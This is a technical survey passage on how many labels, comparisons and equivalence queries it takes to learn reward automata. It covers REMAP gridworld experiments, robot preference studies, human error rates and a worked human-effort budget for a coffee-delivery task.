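*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) avoids equivalence queries by limiting the size of the candidate rules, which are temporal logic formulas. The learner collects labels until no remaining formula differs from its current one. Across 36 target formulas, it needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond an initial ten when any sequence was allowed, or about 16 in total. If two comparisons replace one label, replacing half of these labels would take about 16 comparisons.

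Roy and Huang's learner can also ask the teacher for a hint in ordinary language. In an example with a delivery robot, the hint that a delivery should follow each pickup reduces the number of labels from 20 to 16. By contrast, it takes more than one comparison to save a single label, even in language 5. The average benefit of hints is smaller than in this example, since correct hints reduced the number of queries by at most 16%.

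### When comparisons pay

Suppose a label costs a, a comparison costs b, and saving one label takes r comparisons. Replacing labels with comparisons then lowers the total cost when a/b is greater than r. In the robot task, r was 2.03, so a label would have to cost more than about twice as much as a comparison for comparisons to lower the total.

The next table applies the prices to the Tomita languages and shows how much the total cost changed when the learner could use comparisons as well as labels.

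| Language | Price 1 | Price 2 | Price 4 | Price 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +25% | +22% | +5% | −3% |
| 2 | +61% | +26% | −2% | −36% |
| 3 | +33% | −1% | −15% | −36% |
| 4 | +39% | +43% | +31% | +4% |
| 5 | +18% | −11% | −33% | −53% |
| 6 | +34% | +7% | −4% | −12% |
| 7 | +54% | +45% | +39% | +18% |

If a label and a comparison count equally, adding comparisons raises the weighted total of queries for all seven languages. If a label counts as much as eight comparisons, adding comparisons lowers the total for five of the languages, but a learner for language 4 or 7 would still have a lower total with labels alone.

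The learner can choose its queries using a label price other than the real one. Suppose a label in language 4 really costs 8. Using labels alone then costs 132.8 in total, and a learner that uses the real price spends 138.7. A learner that chooses as if labels cost 1 makes only 10.5 comparisons and spends 110.5. The first few comparisons save far more labels each than later ones do, so it makes sense to raise the learner's price setting only while each additional label saved takes fewer than a/b extra comparisons.

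The same reasoning applies to single queries. Suppose a comparison has probability s of making a particular label unnecessary. Trying the comparison first costs b + (1 − s)a on average, while asking for the label immediately costs a, so the comparison is worth trying if s is greater than b/a. If a label costs 8 times as much as a comparison, more than one comparison in eight has to save a label. About four in five did in language 5, but only one in twelve did in language 7.

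## Checking the bounds against gridworld and robot experiments

The experiments closest to the theory use an ideal teacher, a program that already has the automaton and never makes a mistake. In other experiments, an agent acts in an environment and observes the rewards itself. Robotics researchers have asked people for comparisons, but mostly to learn rewards with no memory. The counts from these three kinds of experiment differ widely, and only those from the first kind can be checked directly against the bounds on comparisons.

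### REMAP on 14 gridworld tasks

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four tasks in the OfficeWorld gridworld and ten in CraftWorld. CraftWorld is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent collects materials and makes tools in a set order while avoiding hazards. They ran REMAP 100 times on each task, using a program that met all of REMAP's assumptions as the teacher.

With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned the correct machine every time. The number of comparisons closely followed the formula

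C = 0.2114 · N ln N,

where N is the number of distinct sequences in the finished table. The fit has an R² of 0.993, so the formula accounts for almost all the variation in the counts. L* would fill the same table with N value queries.

| Sequences in the table | Comparisons by the formula | Comparisons per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,460 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 19,471 | 1.9 |

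The first row can't be right, because sorting 100 sequences takes at least 99 comparisons. For any table with fewer than about 110 sequences, the formula gives less than the minimum of N − 1 comparisons, where N is the number of sequences, so it isn't valid for very small machines.

For larger tables, the close fit doesn't show that the formula needs the logarithm. Between 1,000 and 10,000 sequences, ln N rises by only a third, so a constant rate of 1.7 comparisons per sequence would stay within 17% of the formula. The earlier analysis of ties predicts that the rate levels off when the number of reward levels is fixed, and these counts can't distinguish that from logarithmic growth.

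REMAP made too few comparisons to be doing anything like an ordinary sort. Quicksort averages about 2N ln N comparisons when all the items differ, nearly ten times as many. REMAP needs fewer because most sequences tie with many others.

The machines in these tests have slightly more states than the published diagrams show. The published reward machines stop at a terminal state, so Hsiung and colleagues added an absorbing state to follow it. They also added a state in six of the CraftWorld tasks because two arrows could apply at once, for example when an agent collected two materials in the same step.

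### The bound for one task

One of the OfficeWorld tasks is to bring paper to a desk without running into an obstacle. Its three propositions are "the agent has the paper", "the agent hits an obstacle" and "the agent is at the desk", which give 2³ = 8 symbols. If a delivery earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the smallest Moore machine has four states: "no paper", "has paper", "just delivered" and "finished or failed".

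This machine is small enough to work through by hand. Let p, t and d be the symbols in which only the paper, obstacle or desk proposition, respectively, is true. Suppose the teacher returns the shortest counterexamples and the solver begins by assigning a reward of 0.

| Step | New sequences | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the first table | 9 | 9 |
| Add the counterexample pd and its prefixes | 16 | 25 |
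| Add the suffix d | 22 | 47 |
| Add the counterexample tpd and its prefixes | 45 | 92 |
| Add the suffix pd | 43 | 135 |

The first proposal never gives a reward, so the teacher returns pd. The second has three states and treats a collision as a return to the start. It therefore rewards tpd, in which the agent hits an obstacle before fetching and delivering the paper. The third proposal is correct.

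The fitted formula gives about 140 comparisons for 135 sequences, just above the minimum of 134. With n = 4, k = 8, V = 2 and m = 3, the theorem for REMAP allows up to 684 sequences, for which N ln N is about 4,500 comparisons, or about 30 times the formula's figure.

Many of the 135 sequences are needed only because of symbols that may never occur. If the agent can't do more than one of picking up paper, hitting an obstacle and reaching the desk in the same step, only four of the eight symbols are possible: the three single events and "nothing happened". With those four, the same run needs 63 sequences. With all 256 symbols of the full office gridworld, it would need 4,599. The learner in the experiment had an advantage because the task's alphabet contained only the three propositions that matter.

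Hsiung and colleagues also used the six largest CraftWorld tasks to measure how N varies with the number of symbols, the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Six tasks provide at most six combinations of n and k, too few to separate their effects. The hand calculation for the desk task is easier to interpret. Each extra prefix of a counterexample adds 22 sequences to the table, and each extra symbol adds 18.

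### When the teacher only tests a sample

In a second set of runs, the teacher tested each proposal on random sequences instead of comparing the two automata directly. The sequences had random lengths averaging five symbols, and every symbol was equally likely. As the teacher tested more sequences per proposal, the share of correct machines rose toward 100%, and the reward lost by an agent trained on the learned machine fell toward zero.

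The desk task shows why small samples fail. Only one random sequence in 64 ends in a delivery. If the teacher tests 25 sequences, it has a 67% chance of seeing no delivery and accepting a machine that never gives a reward. With 100 sequences the chance is 21%, and with 500 it is below 0.1%.

The three-state proposal is wrong on 3.2% of random sequences, so the teacher is more likely to catch it. But if the learner stopped there, its machine would be right almost 97% of the time and still give no penalty for hitting an obstacle before picking up the paper. An agent trained on it could take a shortcut through the obstacles.

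Hsiung and colleagues also report that REMAP made significantly more comparisons with sampling than with exact equivalence queries. Long counterexamples are a likely reason. In the desk task, a random counterexample to the three-state proposal has 7.6 symbols on average, while the shortest has three. The additional prefixes would add about 100 sequences to the 135 already in the table.

The comparisons may still be the smaller part of the teacher's work. For a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the formula of Hsiung and colleagues requires 508 samples to accept a third proposal. Finding the errors in the first two proposals takes about 64 and 31 samples on average. The teacher would therefore judge about 600 sequences for the equivalence queries, compared with 140 comparisons for the table. The formula for C does not include these sequences.

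### Counts from agents that learn by acting

The treasure hunt of Rens and colleagues has five states and five symbols, and it took an average of 835 value queries. Their other task, Cube, took 850. In Cube, an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with two squares labelled a and two labelled b, and its rewards depend on the order in which it visits them. Their diagram for Cube has seven states, but L* found an equivalent machine with six.

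These counts are surprisingly high for such small machines. In the treasure hunt, every state gives a different set of immediate rewards, so a table that starts with one column per symbol identifies all five states without any counterexample. The table has 26 rows and five columns, or 130 cells, and 105 queries are enough to fill it because each query returns the reward after every event. For Cube, a table built with binary search has at most 91 cells.

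The agent also found an average of 509 counterexamples in the treasure hunt and 248 in Cube. L* can make at most four wrong proposals for a five-state machine and five for a six-state one, so these counts must include something besides rejected proposals, possibly repeated encounters with the same error. The query counts may also include repeats, because the method restarts L* when it finds a counterexample. They show how many queries one implementation made, but they are a poor test of the bound.

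For the same reason, the bound of Rens and colleagues looks tighter than it is. With a constant of 1, k² + kmn² equals 835 in the treasure hunt when m is about 6.5, and 850 in Cube when m is about 12. Episodes in the experiments lasted 507 and 75 steps, so counterexamples could be much longer than these values of m. The agreement at these values is not evidence of how many questions the machines require.

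Other learners of this kind record different information in their tables. According to Hsiung and colleagues, Gaon and Brafman (2020) and Xu and others (2021) record yes-or-no answers, while Dohmen and others (2022) record how often each reward occurs. Their query counts therefore measure different things.

Velasquez and colleagues suspect that a teacher who answered equivalence queries explicitly might improve the results. Without one, the number of counterexamples depends on where the agent goes, so an agent that avoids a dangerous corner of the map will never discover that its machine is wrong there.

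L* needed only 11 labels on Shah and colleagues' robot task when a program acted as the teacher, partly because the robot started with one of the rules.

The 2026 work on PALS is further from the setting of the bounds. Fishell and colleagues learn a strategy for playing a game, so the states of their automaton record what the player should do, not what earns a reward. They use tree search to look for counterexamples, which are moves that the source of preferences ranks above those of the current strategy. They tested the method on Taxi, a standard game in which a driver picks up and delivers passengers, and compared it with two other learning methods on a set of further games. The tests measured how well the learned strategies play. Even an exact query count would not transfer to reward automata, because a task with a simple reward can require a complicated strategy, or vice versa.

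### How many comparisons people answered in robot studies

In a series of robot studies, people answered far fewer comparisons, typically six to 20 for each reward function learned.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to teach a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The cup had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. Each participant answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under each of four conditions, 80 in total. The reward was a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop, added up over the whole motion.

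The robot started with demonstrations in which the teacher had attended to some features and neglected others. In two conditions, the robot kept what it had learned about the well-taught features, discarded what it had learned about the neglected one, and assumed that irrelevant objects did not matter. It then chose the comparisons it expected to be most informative. In two conditions, it told people which feature to focus on. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward after ten answers, and they worked best together.

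The improved starting point gave similar results in simulations. Averaged over 20 set-ups, it raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The instructions were less reliable. When only one feature was uncertain, the simulated results improved at first and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant raised the same problem, unsure how much weight to give the named feature.

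In the *CRED* (2026) study, each participant answered six comparisons per task. The reward in the tabletop task depended on the length of the robot's path and how often it passed over fruit, accessories and electronics. The median correlation between the learned reward and the true one was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods.

Six answers can distinguish at most 64 cases if the person always picks one of two options. The learned reward can still reach a correlation of 0.97 because the robot only has to learn the rough ratio between the weights on electronics and path length. The true weights are −2 for electronics, −1 for path length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories. If the four features varied independently and by equal amounts, a learned reward that ignored fruit and accessories would still have a correlation of 0.998, and one that also gave electronics and path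 length equal weight would reach 0.95.

Earlier studies used similar numbers of questions:

- *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) asked ten people with driving experience to answer 20 plain comparisons, and another 20 that came with a question about features.
- *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) used 30 comparisons per person, 15 for each of two ways of choosing questions, with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot. One of the methods produced several pairs that people could not tell apart.
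- *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) asked ten people for 50 comparisons each. Three reward models received 15 apiece, and the other five tested the predictions. One model was linear, while the other two could represent curved relationships.
- *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes experiments with 24 users of a moon-landing game and 13 groups who taught a robot arm. The learner had to separate the preferences of two people without knowing who gave which ranking. In the robot task, choosing questions carefully helped early on, but random questions did about as well by the end of 15.

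In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), participants designing four robot signals made an average of 15.3 queries across all four. They made an average of 72.7 exploratory choices in another interface, where they could look for appealing behaviours themselves. The aim was to learn features for later use, so neither number measures how many queries or choices it takes to learn a finished reward function.

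None of these studies had to recover an automaton. A weighted sum of features totaled over a motion can't represent the order of events. Fetching coffee and then visiting the office gives the same totals as doing them in the reverse order, so both earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A designer could add a feature for "reached the office with coffee", but that would supply by hand the memory that an automaton learner has to discover.

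By the earlier counting argument, ten choices without ties are too few to identify every two-level automaton with up to three states and two symbols. If ties are allowed, ten comparisons could at best identify all those with up to four states.

### The counts side by side

The table gives the count for learning one machine or one reward function. The rows with no states or symbols concern rewards without an automaton.

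| Task and source | States | Symbols | Teacher | Query | Count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 gridworld tasks, Hsiung and colleagues | varied | varied | program | comparison | 0.2114 · N ln N | equivalence queries |
| Paper to desk, calculated from the fit | 4 | 8 | program | comparison | about 140 | 3 equivalence queries |
| Treasure hunt, Rens and colleagues | 5 | 5 | environment | value | 835 | failed attempts to produce a sequence |
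| Cube, Rens and colleagues | 6 | 2 | environment | value | 850 | failed attempts to produce a sequence |
| Carrying a cup, Merker and colleagues | none | none | 12 people | comparison | 10 | demonstrations, choice of features |
| Tabletop, *CRED* | none | none | people | comparison | 6 | choice of features |
| Driving, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* | none | none | 10 people | comparison | 20 | choice of features |
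| Simulations and robot, *Asking Easy Questions* | none | none | 15 and 12 people | comparison | 15 | the same people's answers for the other method |
| Shots at targets, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* | none | none | 10 people | comparison | 15 | 5 test comparisons |
| Robot arm, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* | none | none | 13 groups | ranking | 15 | questions used to evaluate the result |

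The simplest rewards have the lowest counts in the table, and the row with the best evidence leaves out equivalence queries. None of the table's counts for automata come from people.

### Loose analysis and easy tasks

In the desk task, the published limit is about 32 times the estimated number of comparisons. Most of that gap comes from the analysis.

The logarithm accounts for the largest part of the gap, a factor of 6.3, and a learner that uses ties doesn't need it. At the limit of 684 sequences, N ln N allows 6.5 comparisons per sequence, while the fitted formula gives 1.04 for the actual table.

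The analysis also overestimates the size of the table:

- It includes a counterexample for the proposal that the teacher accepts.
- It allows four columns, although a four-state machine with two levels needs at most three.
- It counts some prefixes twice, once in their own right and once as extensions of shorter prefixes.
- It counts cells, and some sequences fill more than one cell.

Correcting for these reduces the limit from 684 sequences to 355, a factor of 1.9. Including the logarithm, loose analysis therefore accounts for a factor of about 12.

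The remaining factor of 2.6, from 355 sequences to 135, comes from the task and the teacher. The limit allows for four counterexamples of three symbols each and three more prefixes to close the table. The run needed only two counterexamples, one of two symbols and one of three, and no other prefixes. The counterexample pd revealed two states at once, since the agent has the paper after p and has delivered it after d.

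A teacher that returns long counterexamples could remove this advantage. If it answered the second proposal with t, then 97 steps in which nothing happens, then p and d, the table would grow from 135 sequences to 2,269. A low measured count may therefore reflect short counterexamples as much as an easy task, and a program that compares two automata directly tends to find short ones.

The worst case did not occur in merging either. In the desk task, the table grows four times after the first fill. If each merge stepped through the whole sorted list, merging alone could take 295 comparisons, more than twice the total the formula predicts. The measured counts are too low for that. At 10,000 sequences, the formula gives 1.9 comparisons per sequence, and sorting uses at least one of them.

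The gridworld tasks are easy because short suffixes are enough to tell their states apart, which probably matters more as machines grow. Most of the tasks consist of a few subtasks in a fixed order, with success or failure states that the machine never leaves. In the desk task, the longest suffix has two symbols. A task whose states differed only after long sequences would need longer counterexamples, and every stored prefix would add another row for each symbol.

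For the agents that learn by acting, the gap is in the opposite direction. Rens and colleagues' counts are six to nine times the size of an efficient table, so a tighter theorem would not have predicted them. Storing answers and continuing from the old table after a counterexample would probably reduce such counts more than a better bound would.

The robot arm needed ten comparisons and the desk machine 140 because the robot needs only approximate values for a few weights, and a small error in a weight usually changes its behaviour only slightly. In the desk machine, each of the four states has eight arrows, and sending one of those 32 arrows to the wrong state can make an agent ignore an obstacle. This difference is unrelated to either cause above. Without counterexamples, even a perfectly efficient learner would need roughly 40 comparisons to identify an arbitrary machine with four states,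 eight symbols and two reward levels.

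## Turning query counts into human effort

Teaching a reward automaton takes more of a person's time than answering each query once. Someone also has to approve the finished automaton, and some queries need repeating because people make mistakes.

A five-state version of the coffee task shows how this effort adds up. The agent must collect coffee (c), then sugar (s), and then reach the office (o), without hitting an obstacle (t). A fifth symbol means that nothing happened. A delivery earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the states are "no coffee", "has coffee", "has both", "just delivered" and "finished or failed".

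If the teacher returns the shortest counterexamples, REMAP proposes two wrong reward functions. The first never gives a reward, and the teacher returns cso. The second treats a collision as a return to the start, and the teacher returns tcso. The finished table has 140 distinct sequences, so comparing the empty sequence with each of the others takes 139 comparisons, or about 16 minutes at seven seconds each.

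### Checking a proposal with random sequences

This count leaves out the equivalence queries, which a person can't answer directly. The person can instead judge a random sample of sequences. By the rule of Hsiung and colleagues, the kth check (here k is the number of the check, not of symbols) must test at least

(1/e) · (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

sequences, where e is the error rate to allow and d is the allowed probability of failure. A machine with an error rate above e then passes the kth check with probability at most d/2^k. These probabilities add up to less than d, however many checks there are.

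For e = d = 0.05, five states and two reward levels, REMAP needs at most 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 checks. These test 74, 88, 102, 116, 130 and 144 sequences, or 654 in total. With ten states, the maximum rises to 11 checks and 1,579 sequences.

The total is an upper bound because a check stops at its first counterexample. Only the check that accepts the machine has to run to the end. In the coffee task, that is the third check, which has 102 sequences. Hsiung and colleagues also remove duplicates before testing, which would eliminate about a fifth of these sequences.

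The person has to give the true level of every sampled sequence, or at least show whether the machine's prediction is right. A comparison can check the prediction if the learner picks a stored sequence from the predicted level and asks the person to compare it with the sample. Any answer other than a tie reveals a counterexample. At the ceiling, these checks would take 654 comparisons, nearly five times as many as the table.

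### What random sequences miss

The guarantee covers only the distribution the samples come from. In the coffee task, only one in 137 of Hsiung and colleagues' random sequences, which average five symbols, ends in a delivery. The machine that never gives a reward is therefore wrong less than 1% of the time, well within the 5% limit, and has a 58% chance of passing the first check. The second proposal is wrong on one sequence in 165 and has about the same chance of passing the second check. The learner ends up with the correct machine only about 17% of the time.

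Lowering e to 0.6% would cover both errors, but the third check alone would then take 846 sequences. Choosing better tests takes less effort. Hsiung and colleagues added sequences that follow the true machine's transitions when they measured the accuracy of learned machines. Their test sets contained about 35,000 sequences for the smaller tasks and up to 24.6 million for the larger ones. Only a program could judge that many, and generating the added sequences requires the true machine.

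A person can instead provide one successful run, and the learner can vary it. Inserting one event anywhere in cso gives 17 different sequences, including tcso, which exposes the error in the second proposal. This works because the missing rule concerns a single event. A rule involving two events might need many more variants.

If the person can set a limit on the number of states, a systematic list of tests is another option. The finished table already rules out every other machine with up to five states. The W-method can rule out those with six using at most 357 more sequences, provided all the answers are correct.

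### How often to repeat a question

People make mistakes even with clear instructions. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with reinforcement learning experience compared clips of a hopping robot, with instructions to prefer movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. They got 12.8% of their pairwise answers wrong, as measured against the true reward.

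Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the learner takes the majority of r answers, where r is odd. Half of the 2^r possible patterns of right and wrong answers have a wrong majority. When p is below one half, each of these patterns has probability at most (p(1 − p))^(r/2). The majority is therefore wrong with probability at most ½ · (2√(p(1 − p)))^r. For all C answers to be right with probability at least 1 − d, it is enough to make this d/C or less, which requires

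r ≥ ln(C/(2d)) / ln(1/(2√(p(1 − p)))).

For C = 100, p = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the right-hand side is 13.5, so 15 repeats are enough, though an exact calculation shows that 11 will do. With 11 repeats, all 100 majority answers are right 97% of the time, compared with 91% for nine. The learner needs 1,100 answers instead of 100, but without repeats the chance of getting all 100 right is about one in 38,000. The number of questions matters much less than the error rate, since doubling C adds fewer than two repeats.

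The learner can save more than half of these answers by stopping early. If it repeats each question until one answer has come up four more times than the other, the more frequent answer is wrong with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)⁴), or about one in 6,600 for p = 0.1. This takes five answers per question on average, or 500 in total.

### Mistakes that repeats do not remove

Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent. If a person overlooks the same collision every time, eleven answers are no better than one.

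Asking the same person twice reveals only the random part of the error, because a mistake made the same way both times counts as agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts compared Chinese paintings, and each judged 30 pairs a second time. They repeated their answers 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. If there were only two possible answers and the mistakes were independent, this would mean an error rate of about 3% to 12%.

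Asking several people helps only if they don't share the mistake. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot movements. A high-scoring movement can look clumsy, so for some pairs most of the volunteers preferred the movement with the lower total reward, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's preferences also depended systematically on where a segment started and ended, not only on its total reward.

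Someone judging the coffee task might prefer an agent that has collected coffee and sugar to one that has done nothing. This is a reasonable judgment of progress, but both sequences earn 0. A learner that allows only two reward levels will incorrectly assign 1 to collecting coffee and sugar.

A false tie can instead merge two states. Suppose the learner compares tcso with cso to check its second proposal, and the person misses the collision at the start and declares a tie. The proposal predicts the same reward for both, so it passes. If no other test exposes the error, the learner stops with four states, and "failed" remains merged with "no coffee".

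Even errors that the learner detects lead to extra questions, as in the test by Shah and colleagues on a three-state language.

### Are comparisons faster and more reliable?

Shah and colleagues describe comparisons as relatively inexpensive and less prone to mistakes than labels. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) more cautiously says that comparisons are popular because researchers assume they are easier than absolute scores. Three studies timed both kinds of feedback.

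Zhao and colleagues had the same experts rate and compare the same paintings on five qualities, such as composition and colour. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) asked eight people how well captions matched images. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is the closest to automata learning. Its 20 participants judged one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and had only two ratings to choose from, so each rating was equivalent to a label.

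| Study | Time per rating or label | Time per comparison | Agreement on ratings | Agreement on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 12–46 s | 21–28 s | 28.7% unanimous | 42.4% unanimous |
| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | 10.2 s | 9.5 s | 85% between two people | 90–95% between two people |
| *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* | 4.3 s | 6.9 s | not reported | not reported |

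The times for paintings are the range of the experts' median times, and the other times are averages. For paintings and captions, the researchers converted the ratings to comparisons before calculating agreement.

The first two studies support the claim about reliability. In the caption study, however, the captions within one set of pairs differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, which made the choices easy. Agreement was lower when the captions were closer in quality.

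The evidence on speed is mixed. The caption study found no clear difference, though it cites a study by Bethi and colleagues in which rating a work of art took 27 seconds and comparing two took 10. With robot clips, comparisons took about 60% longer than labels, and participants found them more demanding. Comparisons can also take longer overall because there are more of them. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours rating 50 paintings and 108 hours comparing 612 pairs of them. An automaton learner avoids this increase by comparing each new sequence with only one or a few stored ones.

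Labels can also be reliable when the categories are clear. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a collection of robot failures, reports 92.5% agreement between people who labelled them from a fixed vocabulary.

If labels are faster to give than comparisons, they can have a higher error rate and still take less time overall. At the speeds measured with robot clips, 100 comparisons with a 10% error rate take about 34 seconds each, including repeats. Labels with a 15% error rate need about seven answers per question but take 31 seconds per question. With a 20% error rate, labels take 43 seconds per question, so comparisons are faster.

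Ties are another problem for comparisons. In the coffee task, 120 of the 139 correct answers (86%) are ties. Zhao and colleagues' experts declared ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. *Residual Reward Models* asked its volunteers to avoid ties. Someone teaching an automaton should instead be told to declare a tie whenever two sequences earn the same reward, however different they look. With only two reward levels, it may be simpler to ask whether the agent has just made a successful delivery.

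All these times are for pictures or short clips. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used 200-step clips because 50 steps were too short to judge the behaviour. If a task's outcome depends on an early event, people may need to see the whole sequence.

### A complete budget for the coffee task

The budget assumes that 10% of answers are wrong and that the mistakes are independent. It starts with two labels, one for the empty sequence and one for a successful run that the person provides. These labels determine both reward levels and correct the first proposal. The learner repeats each of the two label questions and each of the 139 comparisons until one answer leads by four.

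The checks need fewer repeats. If an answer agrees with the machine's prediction, the learner moves on. If it disagrees, the learner repeats the question until one side leads by four, because the disagreement may be a mistake. This averages about 1.6 answers per sequence, although the learner misses about one real counterexample in ten.

The table gives times for two speeds. The faster, 6.9 seconds per comparison, comes from the robot clips. The slower, 25 seconds, is about what the experts spent on a pair of paintings and may be more realistic for long sequences.

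| Step | Questions | Answers per question | Answers | Minutes at 6.9 s | Minutes at 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label two sequences | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Fill the table | 139 | 5 | 695 | 80 | 290 |
| Test variants of the successful run | 17 | 1.6 | 27 | 3 | 11 |
| Final random check | 102 | 1.6 | 163 | 19 | 68 |
| Total | 260 | | 895 | 103 | 373 |

The total is between 1.7 and 6.2 hours, whereas the 139 comparisons alone would take 16 minutes at the faster speed. Participants in the two robot studies gave feedback for 21 or 30 minutes at a time, so even 1.7 hours would take four or five such sessions. Dividing the repeats among several people would take less of each person's time and expose mistakes that only one of them makes.

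The easiest way to save effort is to store one useful suffix from each counterexample in the table, instead of every prefix. The learner then needs only 88 comparisons. At five answers per comparison, this saves 255 answers, or 29 minutes at the faster speed. Using the systematic list of up to 357 tests for the final check would add about 47 minutes but catch errors that random sequences rarely reveal.

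Comparing groups of sequences might shorten the checks. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, participants could compare two groups of clips and move any that didn't belong. They produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and their error rate fell from 12.8% to 10.8%, although they found the interface harder to use. A person checking an automaton could similarly look through all the sequences it predicts will earn no reward and pick out the exceptions.

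### Signs that the budget is wrong

If a person prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, the answers form a cycle, and either at least one is wrong or the person is not using a single ranking. If each answer is wrong independently with probability p, a fraction p(1 − p) of triples with three different ranks form a cycle, which is 9% for p = 0.1. The rate for Zhao and colleagues' experts was between 0.10% and 4.47%. If the rate is higher than the budget assumes, the questions need more repeats or clearer instructions. With two reward levels, the contradiction is usually that x ties with y and y ties with z, but x is judged better than z. Detecting this takes extra comparisons between sequences that the learner has already placed.

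The state count may keep growing because of wrong answers. A wrong answer can make a row differ from all the others, and the learner then adds a state that doesn't exist. In the coffee task, each additional stored prefix adds 17 sequences to the table, or about ten minutes of answers at the faster speed. The count may also keep growing because the person has a consistent preference that the automaton cannot represent. If the person prefers quicker deliveries, every delivery time becomes a new reward level, and repeating the questions won't help.

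If the final check includes few rewarded sequences, that is an early warning that the machine may pass random tests but fail on rare sequences. In the coffee task, there is a 47% chance that none of the 102 random sequences includes a successful delivery. The person then approves the machine without having checked a single reward.
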